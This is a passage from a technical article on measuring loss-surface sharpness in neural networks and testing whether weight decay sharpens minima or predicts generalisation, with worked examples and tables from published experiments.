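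Measuring on a sample of the data biases the largest eigenvalue upwards. If half the examples have the Hessian [4 0; 0 0] and half have [0 0; 0 4], a sample of one always gives a largest eigenvalue of 4, but the full average is [2 0; 0 2], with a largest eigenvalue of 2. The trace is 4 in both cases. Without batch normalisation, a random sample gives the right trace on average, but a small one can be far off for a confident classifier. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training images in ten classes have a correct-class probability of 0.5 and the rest have 0.9999. If J is similar for all of them, those 50 images supply almost four fifths of the Gauss-Newton trace, yet a random sample of 500 images has about a 61% chance of including none of them. *Momentum Streams* draws its batches once and reuses them for every model and every probe, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the bias.

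Negative eigenvalues cancel part of the trace, so Granziol reports the trace only where the Hessian is positive definite, and the Frobenius norm elsewhere. Both are worth reporting for every run, since they come from the same probes. How they are scaled also needs to be stated. *Momentum Streams*, for example, divides the trace by the number of weights. Granziol's Frobenius values for the WideResNet, 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ without decay and 1 × 10⁻⁴ with it, are probably mean squared eigenvalues. If so, the 430-fold increase in these values is only a 21-fold increase in the norm itself, which is much closer to the almost 30-fold increase in the largest eigenvalue.

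The last choice is when to measure sharpness. *Momentum Streams* uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In a test of weight decay, this could select an early checkpoint from the run without decay, before increasingly confident predictions have flattened the loss. The comparison would then miss part of weight decay's effect on sharpness.

Training with an L2 penalty leaves a loss gradient of −λw. This gradient doesn't affect Hessian-vector products, but it does affect any measure based on the rise in loss after a perturbation. With λ = 0.0005 and a weight norm of 50, the gradient has length 0.025. A step of 0.01 along it raises the loss by 0.00025, as much as a curvature of 5 would at a true minimum. Averaging the losses at w + d and w − d cancels the gradient's effect.

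### Measures that allow for the size of the weights

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, use the adaptive Hessian

H_ad = diag(|w|) H diag(|w|)

which multiplies entry (i, j) of the Hessian by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight ReLU network, H(10, 0.1) = [0.01 1; 1 100] becomes [1 1; 1 1], the same as at (1, 1). The algorithms above still work if the code multiplies each vector by |w|, entry by entry, before and after the Hessian-vector product.

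They also define finite-scale versions of its trace and largest eigenvalue:

T(σ) = E[L(w + σ|w| ⊙ δ) − L(w)]/σ²

M(σ) = max over ‖v‖ = 1 of [L(w + σ|w| ⊙ v) + L(w − σ|w| ⊙ v) − 2L(w)]/σ²

Here δ has independent standard normal entries. T(σ) is the multiplicative-noise measure of Bjorck and colleagues with the unperturbed loss subtracted and the result divided by σ². As σ shrinks, T(σ) approaches half the trace of H_ad and M(σ) approaches its largest eigenvalue, so the two are not interchangeable. The symmetric steps in M(σ) cancel the slope exactly, but in T(σ) the slope cancels only on average, so using δ and −δ in pairs helps. Cheng and colleagues use σ up to 0.5, which changes a typical weight by about half its size or less.

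The Fisher-Rao norm measures how strongly each example's loss responds to scaling all the weights together:

FR = √((1/N) Σᵢ (w·∇ℓᵢ)²)

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) prints the norm's formula without the inner square. That can't be right in general, because the sum would then equal w·∇L. At a solution with an L2 penalty this is −λ‖w‖², which is negative and has no real square root. In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no biases or normalisation, w·∇ℓᵢ equals k times z·(p − y), so the norm can be computed with forward passes alone. The value of k matters only when comparing different architectures. Mason-Williams and colleagues count 21 layers for ResNet-18, 18 for VGG19 and 26 for their vision transformer.

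Relative flatness looks at one layer, usually the last. Let w_s be the weights leading to output s, and H_st the block of the Hessian for outputs s and t:

κ = Σ_s Σ_t (w_s·w_t) Tr(H_st)

Despite its name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also use a measure they call SAM-sharpness, after sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights. It averages |L(w + d) − L(w)|/ρ over 100 perturbations at distance 0.005ρ, where ρ is SAM's search radius. Because of the absolute value, the slope's positive and negative contributions don't cancel in the average. For a random perturbation of 11 million weights, with ρ = 0.05, a Hessian trace of 1,000 and the gradient of 0.025 from before, the slope contributes several hundred times as much as the curvature. With settings like these, SAM-sharpness would mostly measure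 the gradient.

The measures differ in which rescalings they withstand.

| Measure | Rescaling between ReLU layers | Rescaling a normalised layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace or largest eigenvalue | changes | changes |
| Adaptive Hessian | unchanged | unchanged |
| Finite-scale T(σ) and M(σ) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Fisher-Rao norm | unchanged | unchanged |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | unchanged | unchanged |
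| SAM-sharpness | changes | changes |

The Fisher-Rao norm passes the second test partly because the scale-invariant weights contribute nothing to it when the code computes w·∇ℓ batch by batch with normalisation in training mode. In that mode, the gradient of a batch's loss is perpendicular to these weights.

None of this shows what happens when a network only becomes more confident. The one-weight classifier with an L2 penalty allows a direct comparison, and its relative flatness equals the adaptive curvature, w²p(1 − p).

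| λ | Raw curvature | Adaptive curvature | T(0.5) | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.0052 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

When λ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the classifier makes the same prediction with more confidence. Raw curvature falls by a factor of 6.2, the Fisher-Rao norm by about 4 and adaptive curvature by 2.6, but T(0.5) hardly changes. Noise of this size sometimes pushes the weight below zero, which flips the prediction, and a confident wrong prediction has a high loss. At much higher confidence, T(0.5) starts to rise. A finite-scale measure therefore avoids the confidence effect only if its perturbations are large enough to cause some misclassifications. With a small σ, it behaves like the adaptive Hessian.

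### An exact trace for the last layer

For one layer no random probes are necessary. Taleghani and colleagues derive the exact trace for convolutional networks in which a final convolutional layer leads into global average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions, and then softmax. For one image,

Tr(H) = (Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)) · ‖φ‖²

where φ is the average of the input patches that the layer's filters see. The trace for a data set is the average over its images. The formula covers only the weights of that final layer, and Taleghani and colleagues leave the internal layers as an open problem. It also applies to the more common design with pooling followed by a fully connected layer, where φ is the pooled feature vector.

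The first factor is the trace of A, so this measure also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The formula is a good test of Hutchinson code, because the estimate for the last layer alone should agree with it within the standard error.

Their version of relative flatness needs more care because it keeps only the terms with s = t. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the full sum κ, but it does change the shortened sum. For example, with two equally likely classes and weights u and −u, adding u to both doubles the shortened sum. Cross-entropy gradients never change the sum of the class weight vectors, so any shared component in the random starting weights remains after training unless weight decay shrinks it. The shortened sum can therefore make the undecayed run look sharper because of a component that doesn't affect its predictions.

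### What to report

The first column lists what a write-up of a sharpness measurement should include. The other columns give the usual mistake with each item and the symptom that reveals it.

| Report | Common mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Loss formula, and whether it includes the penalty | Leaving the penalty in | The large cluster of eigenvalues sits at λ instead of zero |
| Which weights count | Dropping biases or a layer in some runs | The length of v differs between runs |
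| Normalisation mode and batch size | Mixing modes, or overwriting the stored averages | Test accuracy differs before and after the measurement |
| Number of examples and how the code picks them | Using too small a sample | The largest eigenvalue keeps falling as the sample grows |
| Solver, iterations and tolerance | Stopping too early | The largest eigenvalue keeps rising with more iterations |
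| Number of probes and standard error | Using too few probes | The sharper run changes with the random seed |
| Scaling of the trace and Frobenius norm | Printing a mean as a total | The "Frobenius norm" is below the largest eigenvalue |
| Checkpoint, training loss and gradient norm | Treating slope as curvature | Halving the perturbation halves the rise in loss instead of quartering it |
| Weight norm and one rescaling-invariant measure | Reading smaller weights as a sharper function | The raw Hessian rises while the invariant measure stays level |

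## Compare runs that differ only in weight decay

A test of whether weight decay sharpens minima should compare runs that differ only in weight decay, because any other difference could also change the sharpness. One of Granziol's comparisons doesn't do this. A VGG-16 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 with Gadam, a variant of Adam with decoupled weight decay and weight averaging, was more accurate than one trained with SGD, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue was almost 40 times as high. But the optimiser, step size, averaging and strength of decay all differed between the two runs, so we can't attribute the result to decay.

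### Set up the runs

A controlled comparison takes five steps:

1. For each random seed, generate the initial weights and the order of the training batches once, and use them for every λ.
2. Train one run for each λ in the grid, including zero, with the same batch size, step sizes and number of epochs.
3. Save checkpoints often, and record the training loss at each one without the L2 penalty.
4. Measure sharpness, weight norm and test performance at the end of every run. This gives the comparison at equal epochs.
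5. In the run without decay, find the checkpoint whose training loss equals the final training loss of the run with decay, and measure again there. This gives the comparison at equal training loss.

When runs share their initial weights and data order, neither can explain a difference in their results. Changing the random seed can alter a model's predictions even when its accuracy stays about the same. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different seeds, each reached about 72% test accuracy, yet any two of them disagreed on about 28% of the test images.

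Setting the same seed does not guarantee that two runs match. If one run draws extra random numbers, such as for dropout or augmentation, its batches may arrive in a different order from then on. The loss on the first batch should be identical for every λ, and so should the image indices in a much later batch. Some GPU operations are not exactly reproducible, so training the run without decay twice from the same seed also helps. The difference between the two copies shows how much variation is unrelated to λ.

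Keeping the step size fixed isolates the effect of λ, but the chosen value may suit one run better than the other. Granziol searched for the best step size at a fixed λ, then tuned λ. If that fixed λ was above zero, the networks without decay trained at a step size chosen for networks with decay, which would make decay look more helpful than it is. Repeating the comparison with the best step size for each λ would show how much of an accuracy gain depends on sharing one step size. The searches for step size and λ should both use validation images, because choosing the λ with the best test accuracy exaggerates its benefit.

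### Equal epochs or equal training loss

Comparing runs at equal epochs shows the effect of adding decay to an existing training recipe. Under cross-entropy, however, the run with decay usually ends with a higher training loss, and curvature falls along with the loss. In the one-weight classifier, decay with λ = 0.001 makes the classifier about 52 times as sharp at t = 10,000, but the difference in training loss accounts for all of this. The run with decay ends at w = 5.25, and the run without decay has the same training loss and curvature when it passes through 5.25 at t ≈ 195.

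In the two-weight network with squared error, comparing the runs at the same loss leaves the difference in sharpness almost as large as it is at the end of training. With λ = 0.1, the network ends with a loss of 0.005 and a Hessian trace of 1.8. A run without decay that is heading for the unbalanced fit (4, ¼) has a trace of 16.04 when it reaches the same loss. The difference remains because decay has balanced the weights.

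If a difference in sharpness disappears at equal training loss, weight decay probably sharpened the network only by stopping its training loss from falling further. If the difference remains, the next things to check are the weight norm and the rescaling-invariant measures. The checkpoint with matching loss from the run without decay can be awkward to compare, because it often comes from early in the run, before the step size has dropped. A separate run without decay, on a shorter schedule that reaches the target loss just as it ends, is a fairer match.

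MacDonald and colleagues matched the training loss when they compared batch sizes, stopping each run once its loss fell below 0.01 on CIFAR-10 or 0.02 on CIFAR-100. But when they varied weight decay, they trained every network for 90 epochs. Granziol also compared decay strengths at equal epochs, as did Mason-Williams and colleagues, so we can't use these results to separate a change in confidence from other effects of decay.

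### Decide how many seeds to run

With matched seeds, the test should use the difference within each pair of runs. Mason-Williams and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and tests whether the larger ones mostly have the same sign. If decay had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so n pairs would all favour decay with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three pairs, 1 in 32 for five and 1 in 1,024 for ten. With fewer than five pairs, the one-sided test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect.

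Pairing the runs revealed a small but consistent effect in their vision transformer (ViT). On CIFAR-10, weight decay reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 39.04 to 38.75 percentage points. With standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20, comparing two independent groups of ten runs would have shown nothing convincing, but the gap shrank in all ten pairs. They report the effect size for this test as a rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 whenever every pair changes in the same direction. It therefore measures consistency, and an effect of 0.3 points can score as high as one of 20 points.

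### Granziol's five networks

Granziol trained five kinds of network with and without L2 regularisation. In the table, each arrow points from the run without decay to the run with it. For the CIFAR-100 networks, Granziol searched for λ between 0.0001 and 0.001.

| Network and data | Decay | Validation or test result | Largest eigenvalue | Other Hessian measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | λ = 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | mean eigenvalue 0.0132 |
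| Logistic regression, MNIST | λ = 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | mean eigenvalue 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | λ = 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | mean eigenvalue 0.0171 |
| MLP, MNIST | off → on | 94.4% → 96.7% | rises | Frobenius norm 0.12 → 0.16 |
| Nine-layer CNN, CIFAR-100 | off → on | gap in loss 1.89 → 1.57 | rises | Frobenius norm 0.01 → 0.02 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | off → on | 73.12% → 77.36% | rises | Frobenius norm 0.00005 → 0.003 |
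| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | off → on | rises by over 5 points | rises almost 30-fold | Frobenius norm 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.0001 |

Every measure of sharpness rises with weight decay in every network, and the size of the rise fits the cross-entropy argument reasonably well. Sharpness rises by a factor of 2 or less in the networks that misclassify many training images. In the two residual networks, which classify at least 99.89% of training images correctly, the Frobenius figures rise by factors of 60 and 430. If those figures are mean squared eigenvalues, as seems likely for the WideResNet, taking square roots reduces the factors to about 8 and 21, still well above the rest.

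The accuracy results are less even. In logistic regression, the validation set had 5,000 images, so the rise from 94.00% to 94.08% is a difference of four images, while the largest eigenvalue rose by 12%. The gains of four and five points in the residual networks are much harder to attribute to chance. But Granziol reports no repeated runs or error bars for any of the five, so we can judge this only by the size of the gains.

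Some of the reported details are inconsistent. Granziol gives the MLP 9,960 parameters, but a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,510. The main text says logistic regression ran for 1,000 epochs, but the appendix sets the step-size schedule's length to 50. On that schedule, the step size falls to 1% of its starting value by epoch 45, which would leave the run without weight decay much less time to flatten.

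For the CNN, Granziol lists training accuracies of 82.2% and 87.2% without saying which run is which. If the first belongs to the run without decay, as the order elsewhere in the paper suggests, decay improved the fit to the training data, and something other than a higher training loss must explain the higher curvature. If the first belongs to the run with decay, decay worsened the fit, which may account for part of the smaller gap in loss.

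Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison. With decay, the WideResNet's Frobenius figure only halves between training mode and evaluation mode, from 0.0001 to 0.000049. Without decay, it falls more than 20,000-fold, from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.8 × 10⁻¹². The sharpness ratio is therefore far larger in evaluation mode almost entirely because the run without decay becomes flatter. A likely reason is that the other images in a batch slightly shift each prediction in training mode. In a network with almost no loss left, these shifts could supply most of the remaining curvature.

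In the revised abstract of May 2021, Granziol repeats the original claim that solutions without L2 regularisation should be less sharp than those with it.

### A sweep of decay strengths

MacDonald and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-18 trained at several decay strengths and initial step sizes. They used batches of 128 and cut the step size tenfold after epochs 50 and 80. They computed the Hessian of the loss without the penalty, using 1,000 random training images and with the network in training mode.

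Networks trained without weight decay ended with a loss close to zero and almost no sharpness, but they had a larger generalisation gap than the sharper networks trained with decay. Sharpness collapsed regularly enough without decay that decay was kept at 0.0005 in the tests of other regularisation methods. Otherwise, the vanishing Hessian would have weakened the correlation between sharpness and generalisation even further.

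This replication improves on Granziol's experiments by covering a range of λ and measuring a loss that definitely excludes the penalty. However, its sample of 1,000 images could miss the few difficult images that contribute most of a very confident network's curvature, which would make the run without decay look flatter than it is.

Limiting a network's confidence can narrow the gap in loss even if the network classifies the same images correctly. The sweep confirms that decay sharpens this network, but the smaller gap alone doesn't show that the network classifies new images better.

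### Ten matched seeds

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the best-controlled published test. They trained ten networks in every condition, using the same ten sets of initial weights and data orders. They trained the image classifiers for 100 epochs using SGD with momentum 0.9 and cross-entropy loss, with λ = 0.0005 in the runs that used weight decay.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, weight decay raised ResNet-18's relative flatness from 34.6 to 59.8 and its Fisher-Rao norm from 0.032 to 0.065. Higher values mean a sharper solution on both measures. Test accuracy did not change significantly (72.0% to 72.1%). Rescaling changes neither measure, so smaller weights alone can't explain the increase, though they might explain it in Granziol's raw Hessians. Lower confidence could still explain it here, because relative flatness contains the factor A.

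The decay in that experiment was very weak. If the loss gradients were zero, T steps of SGD with momentum β would multiply the weights by about e^(−D), where

D = ηλT/(1 − β)

With η = 0.001 and batches of 256, the run has 19,600 steps and D is about 0.10, so decay alone would shrink the weights by only 9% over training. The experiments with other batch sizes and step sizes give a larger D, even though λ is the same.

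| Network on CIFAR-10 | Batch size, step size | D | Relative flatness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 256, 0.001 | 0.10 | 34.6 → 59.8 | 72.0% → 72.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 128, 0.001 | 0.20 | 27.9 → 80.6 | 76.7% → 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 256, 0.01 | 0.98 | 16.6 → 99.0 | 83.8% → 83.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 128, 0.01 | 1.96 | 8.8 → 355 | 85.0% → 87.3% |
| VGG19 | 256, 0.001 | 0.10 | 7.4 → 16.5 | 78.2% → 78.2% |
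| VGG19 | 128, 0.001 | 0.20 | 5.8 → 29.6 | 82.0% → 82.5% |
| VGG19 | 256, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.8 → 237 | 86.5% → 83.6% |
| VGG19 | 128, 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.3 → 609 | 87.3% → 83.9% |

In both networks, the increase in relative flatness gets larger with D, by factors of 1.7, 2.9, 6.0 and 40 for ResNet-18 and 2.2, 5.1, 294 and 457 for VGG19. This is good evidence that decay itself causes the increase. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate λ, since the batch size and step size also change, and most of the runs without decay also become flatter as D grows.

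Accuracy follows no such pattern. At the largest D, ResNet-18 gained 2.3 points and VGG19 lost 3.4. Training accuracy, calculated by adding the accuracy gap to the test accuracy, reached only about 98.8% and 98.5% with decay in the two VGG19 conditions with the larger step size. It reached about 100% in all the other conditions with decay alone. Those two VGG19 conditions had not finished fitting the data, which would raise their curvature and could also explain part of their lower test accuracy.

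The weak decay may also explain why Granziol's residual networks gained so much more. Granziol trained for 300 epochs, mostly at a higher step size. With illustrative values of η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 and batches of 128, D is about 12 on that schedule, more than a hundred times its value in the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Mason-Williams and colleagues.

### Other data sets and transformers

The remaining tests cover CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), vision transformers and a small language model.

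| Network and data | Relative flatness | Fisher-Rao norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 32.1 → 137 | 0.29 → 0.86 | 53.0% → 52.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 8.4 → 45.7 | 0.16 → 0.68 | 57.5% → 58.4% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 347 → 423 | 0.22 → 0.33 | 61.0% → 61.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 112 → 251 | 0.65 → 1.56 | 30.9% → 32.5% |
| Small GPT-2, names | 14.0 → 15.4 | 0.044 → 0.050 | 87.6% → 87.7% |
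| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | no value | 0.48 → 1.00 | 50.3% → 50.3% |
| VGG19, TinyImageNet | no value | 0.34 → 0.21 | 60.4% → 60.4% |

TinyImageNet is the exception to the general rise. Both networks started from weights pretrained on the full ImageNet, and computing relative flatness needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. VGG19's Fisher-Rao norm fell with weight decay, but the value without decay has a standard error of 0.12, so there is no clear change.

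For ResNet-18 the measures conflict. Its Fisher-Rao norm doubled, while its SAM-sharpness fell by 28%. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested only for increases in sharpness, so their significance table doesn't distinguish this fall from no change. Judging by the standard errors, the decrease is real, and a two-sided test would have detected it. A two-sided test is also the better choice when the direction of weight decay's effect on sharpness isn't already known.

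The transformer results point in the same direction as the others. Weight decay sharpened the ViT on both data sets and raised its accuracy slightly but significantly. The language model, a four-layer version of GPT-2, predicts which country a name comes from. It was trained on 12,000 names for 200 epochs with λ = 0.005. Decay raised its relative flatness by 10% but did not significantly change its accuracy.

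Neither test closely resembles large language model training. Both used SGD, and Mason-Williams and colleagues list AdamW among the optimisers they have yet to try. Both networks also fitted their training data completely over many epochs, so the tests don't cover the case D'Angelo and colleagues found in language models, where weight decay lowered the training loss.

### Sharper does not mean more accurate

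The 15 comparisons in the two tables provide much stronger evidence that decay sharpens minima than that the sharper networks generalise better. Relative flatness rose in all 13 settings where Mason-Williams and colleagues could compute it, and the Fisher-Rao norm rose in 14 of 15. Test accuracy rose significantly in five settings, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. It hardly changed in another five and fell in the remaining five, by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

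Calibration improved far more consistently than accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average difference between how confident a network is and how often it is right. Decay lowered it significantly in 13 of the 15 settings, and the two exceptions were the VGG19 conditions that had not finished fitting. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 22.0% to 9.9% even though accuracy dropped by a point. We would expect this if decay mainly limits confidence, because lowering the confidence of an overconfident network improves its calibration. Lower confidence also keeps the curvature of the cross-entropy loss higher. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, had already found that better-calibrated networks were typically at sharper minima than their baselines.

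Relative flatness alone is a poor guide to whether a network has learned anything useful. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels, which the network could only memorise. Its relative flatness, measured on the original training set, averaged 47.1 over five seeds, compared with 33.7 for networks trained on the true labels. Weight decay produced a higher value than either, 59.8, with no loss of accuracy. Judging by these values alone, a reader would probably mistake the network trained with weight decay for the one trained on random labels.

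### The augmentation and SAM runs

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, and with SAM. The table gives the ResNet-18 results.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 relative flatness | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 34.6 | 53.0% | 32.1 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 59.8 | 52.1% | 137 |
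| SAM | 79.4% | 75.1 | 55.6% | 124 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 88.8 | 54.3% | 360 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 69.7% | 2,767 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 70.5% | 4,197 |

On CIFAR-10, the sharper networks were more accurate, and the two rankings matched exactly. This pattern didn't hold on CIFAR-100, where weight decay made the network sharper but less accurate, with or without SAM. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, SAM raised relative flatness from 347 to 1,459 and lowered accuracy by a point.

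Solutions of similar sharpness can also differ in accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's search radius ρ on CIFAR-10. At ρ = 0.005, relative flatness was 57.9, almost the same as with weight decay, but accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 72.1% with decay. At the smallest radius, 0.0025, SAM made the network flatter than the baseline and still raised accuracy to 73.3%. Increasing ρ to 0.25 gave 83.5% accuracy and a relative flatness of 4,876. At ρ = 0.5, relative flatness was nearly as high, at 4,156, but accuracy fell to 62.9%.

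A simpler possible cause of the huge values under augmentation is that the networks fit their training data less closely. With augmentation, training accuracy after 100 epochs was about 99% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about 74% for the ViT, compared with 100% for both baselines. Augmentation gives a network many more distinct images to fit, so after the same number of epochs the network has a higher training loss and makes less confident predictions. Measuring ResNet-18 on the original images instead of the augmented ones barely changed its relative flatness, so the choice of measurement data isn't the reason. A comparison at equal training loss would show how much of the difference remains.

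Image classifiers are commonly trained with both augmentation and weight decay, but these experiments have no condition that combines the two without SAM. The weak effect of decay on accuracy here may therefore not hold for an ordinary recipe, which would use a higher step size, augmentation and a decay strength tuned to both.

### Switch decay off partway through

All of these runs kept λ constant throughout training. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, argues that weight decay affects early learning but matters little near convergence. Bjorck and colleagues built on this finding when they tested decay schedules.

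Because of this timing, a third run for each seed could separate the accuracy benefit of decay from the sharpness of the final solution. This run would use decay for the first part of training and then continue with λ = 0. Under cross-entropy, the predictions can then keep becoming more confident, so the raw Hessian should shrink towards its value in the run that never had decay. If the network becomes much flatter than the one with constant decay but stays as accurate, its accuracy doesn't depend on ending in a sharp region.

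The sharpness may not fall that far, though. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) reports that runs with a small Fisher trace early in training were more likely to end at a minimum with a small Hessian trace, even without strong regularisation later. For cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix when the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions. The early phase may therefore have a lasting effect on curvature, and so could early decay. Measuring sharpness, training loss and weight norm at several checkpoints after the switch would show whether the effect of decay on curvature persists.

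## Test whether sharpness predicts generalisation

To test whether sharpness predicts generalisation, we need many networks whose sharpness varies for reasons other than λ alone, and a score for how closely their ranking by sharpness matches their ranking by generalisation gap.

### Rank correlation

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of networks, check whether the sharper one also has the larger generalisation gap, then compute

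τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts a positive τ. If there is no relationship, τ has a standard deviation of √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))) for n networks. That is 0.25 for 10 networks and 0.09 for 56, so a τ of 0.3 from 10 networks is weak evidence.

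Pooling networks from different training recipes can reverse the sign. Here is an invented example with two values of λ.

| Network | λ | Sharpness | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 0.0005 | 11 | 5 |
| E | 0.0005 | 12 | 6 |
| F | 0.0005 | 13 | 7 |

Among networks with the same λ, the sharper one always has the larger gap, so τ is 1 in both groups, but in each of the nine pairs that mix the two values of λ, the sharper network has the smaller gap. The pooled τ is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2, and someone who saw only that number would conclude that sharper networks generalise slightly better.

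### The 2,187 networks of Jiang and colleagues

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, designed an experiment to address this problem. They chose three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser and weight decay, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped each run when its training cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded runs that never reached it. With five repeats and a second data set of house-number photographs, the total came to more than 10,000 networks.

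For each setting, they computed τ among the three networks that differed only in that setting, and averaged it over all 729 combinations of the other six. They then averaged the seven results into one score. This is stricter than pooling all the networks. In their example, a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guesses would have a pooled τ of 0.362 but an averaged score of only 0.11. They call the averaged score only a "small step" towards identifying causes.

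They measured sharpness without the Hessian, by searching for the largest change to the weights that kept training error at or below 10%. They counted a network as sharp if a small change reached that limit. The change was either random or the worst they could find, and either the same size for all weights or scaled to each weight. τ and the averages below refer to the gap in accuracy.

| Measure | Pooled τ | Average over seven settings | Only λ varies |
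|---|---|---|---|
| Worst change, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.741 |
| Worst change, same for all weights | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.592 |
| Random change, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.147 |
| Random change, same for all weights | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.609 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.551 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.124 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.232 |

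When only λ varied, the best sharpness measure ranked about 87% of pairs of networks correctly. Guessing that the network with more weight decay has the smaller generalisation gap did practically as well, scoring 0.735. Within these groups, then, there is no sign that sharpness added anything to what λ already predicted.

Ranking the networks by weight decay and ranking them by sharpness each disagreed with the generalisation gap in about 13% of pairs, so the two rankings disagreed with each other in at most about 26%. The network with stronger decay was therefore flatter in at least roughly three quarters of pairs, the opposite of what Granziol found with the Hessian. Two features of the design could explain the difference. All the networks stopped at nearly the same training loss, which removes much of the difference in confidence, and the changes to the weights were large enough to cause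 misclassifications.

The result also depends on when training stops. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the best measure's score for λ fell from 0.741 to 0.185.

They tried to get closer to a causal claim by measuring how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps predict which has the larger generalisation gap, when up to two of their training settings are already known. In the least favourable case, the best measure removed about 5% of the uncertainty over which gap was larger.

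Averaging over hundreds of groups can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used the same two data sets as the earlier work to test 24 measures derived from it. Each measure predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one set of conditions. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. A population test should therefore report results for its worst groups as well as the average.

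### Change the optimiser or keep training

Another way to get networks that generalise differently is to corrupt part of the training data. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 500 and 5,000 correctly labelled images respectively. They added wrongly labelled images to each training set, from none up to the number of correct ones. The networks learned all the correct and wrong labels perfectly, but test error rose with the number of wrong labels.

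One study measured sharpness with the box measure of Keskar and colleagues, at the first epoch with no training errors. Under SGD, flatter networks tended to generalise better, though with a lot of scatter. In a small fully connected network, this relationship broke down when SGD was replaced with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for flat regions. Test error hardly changed with the optimiser, so sharpness had changed for reasons unrelated to generalisation. The relationship broke down less in a ResNet-50 trained with Adam on CIFAR-10.

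Zhang and colleagues also trained one network for 1,000 epochs after it reached zero training error at epoch 140. Its sharpness kept falling although its predicted classes stayed the same. The ranking across networks mostly survived this extra training, presumably because all the networks became flatter. When only some networks use weight decay, the ranking loses this protection, because those networks stop gaining confidence while the others continue.

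Partway through the extra training, they rescaled the layers by a factor of 5.9, as Dinh and colleagues had proposed. Sharpness jumped, then quickly fell back as SGD continued. This suggests that ordinary training rarely stays at such badly balanced points, but the result doesn't make sharpness comparable between runs with different weight norms.

Only the probability that randomly drawn weights give the same predicted classes kept predicting generalisation under all three optimisers. It corresponds to the volume of weight space that produces those predictions, so it is closer to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original argument than curvature at a single point is. However, Jiang and colleagues had warned that random labels change the data set artificially, and that conclusions drawn from using them might not hold in typical training.

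### Larger models and adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness removes the rescaling problem, but it did not reliably predict generalisation in larger models. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested it on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on two pretrained models: CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet, and BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

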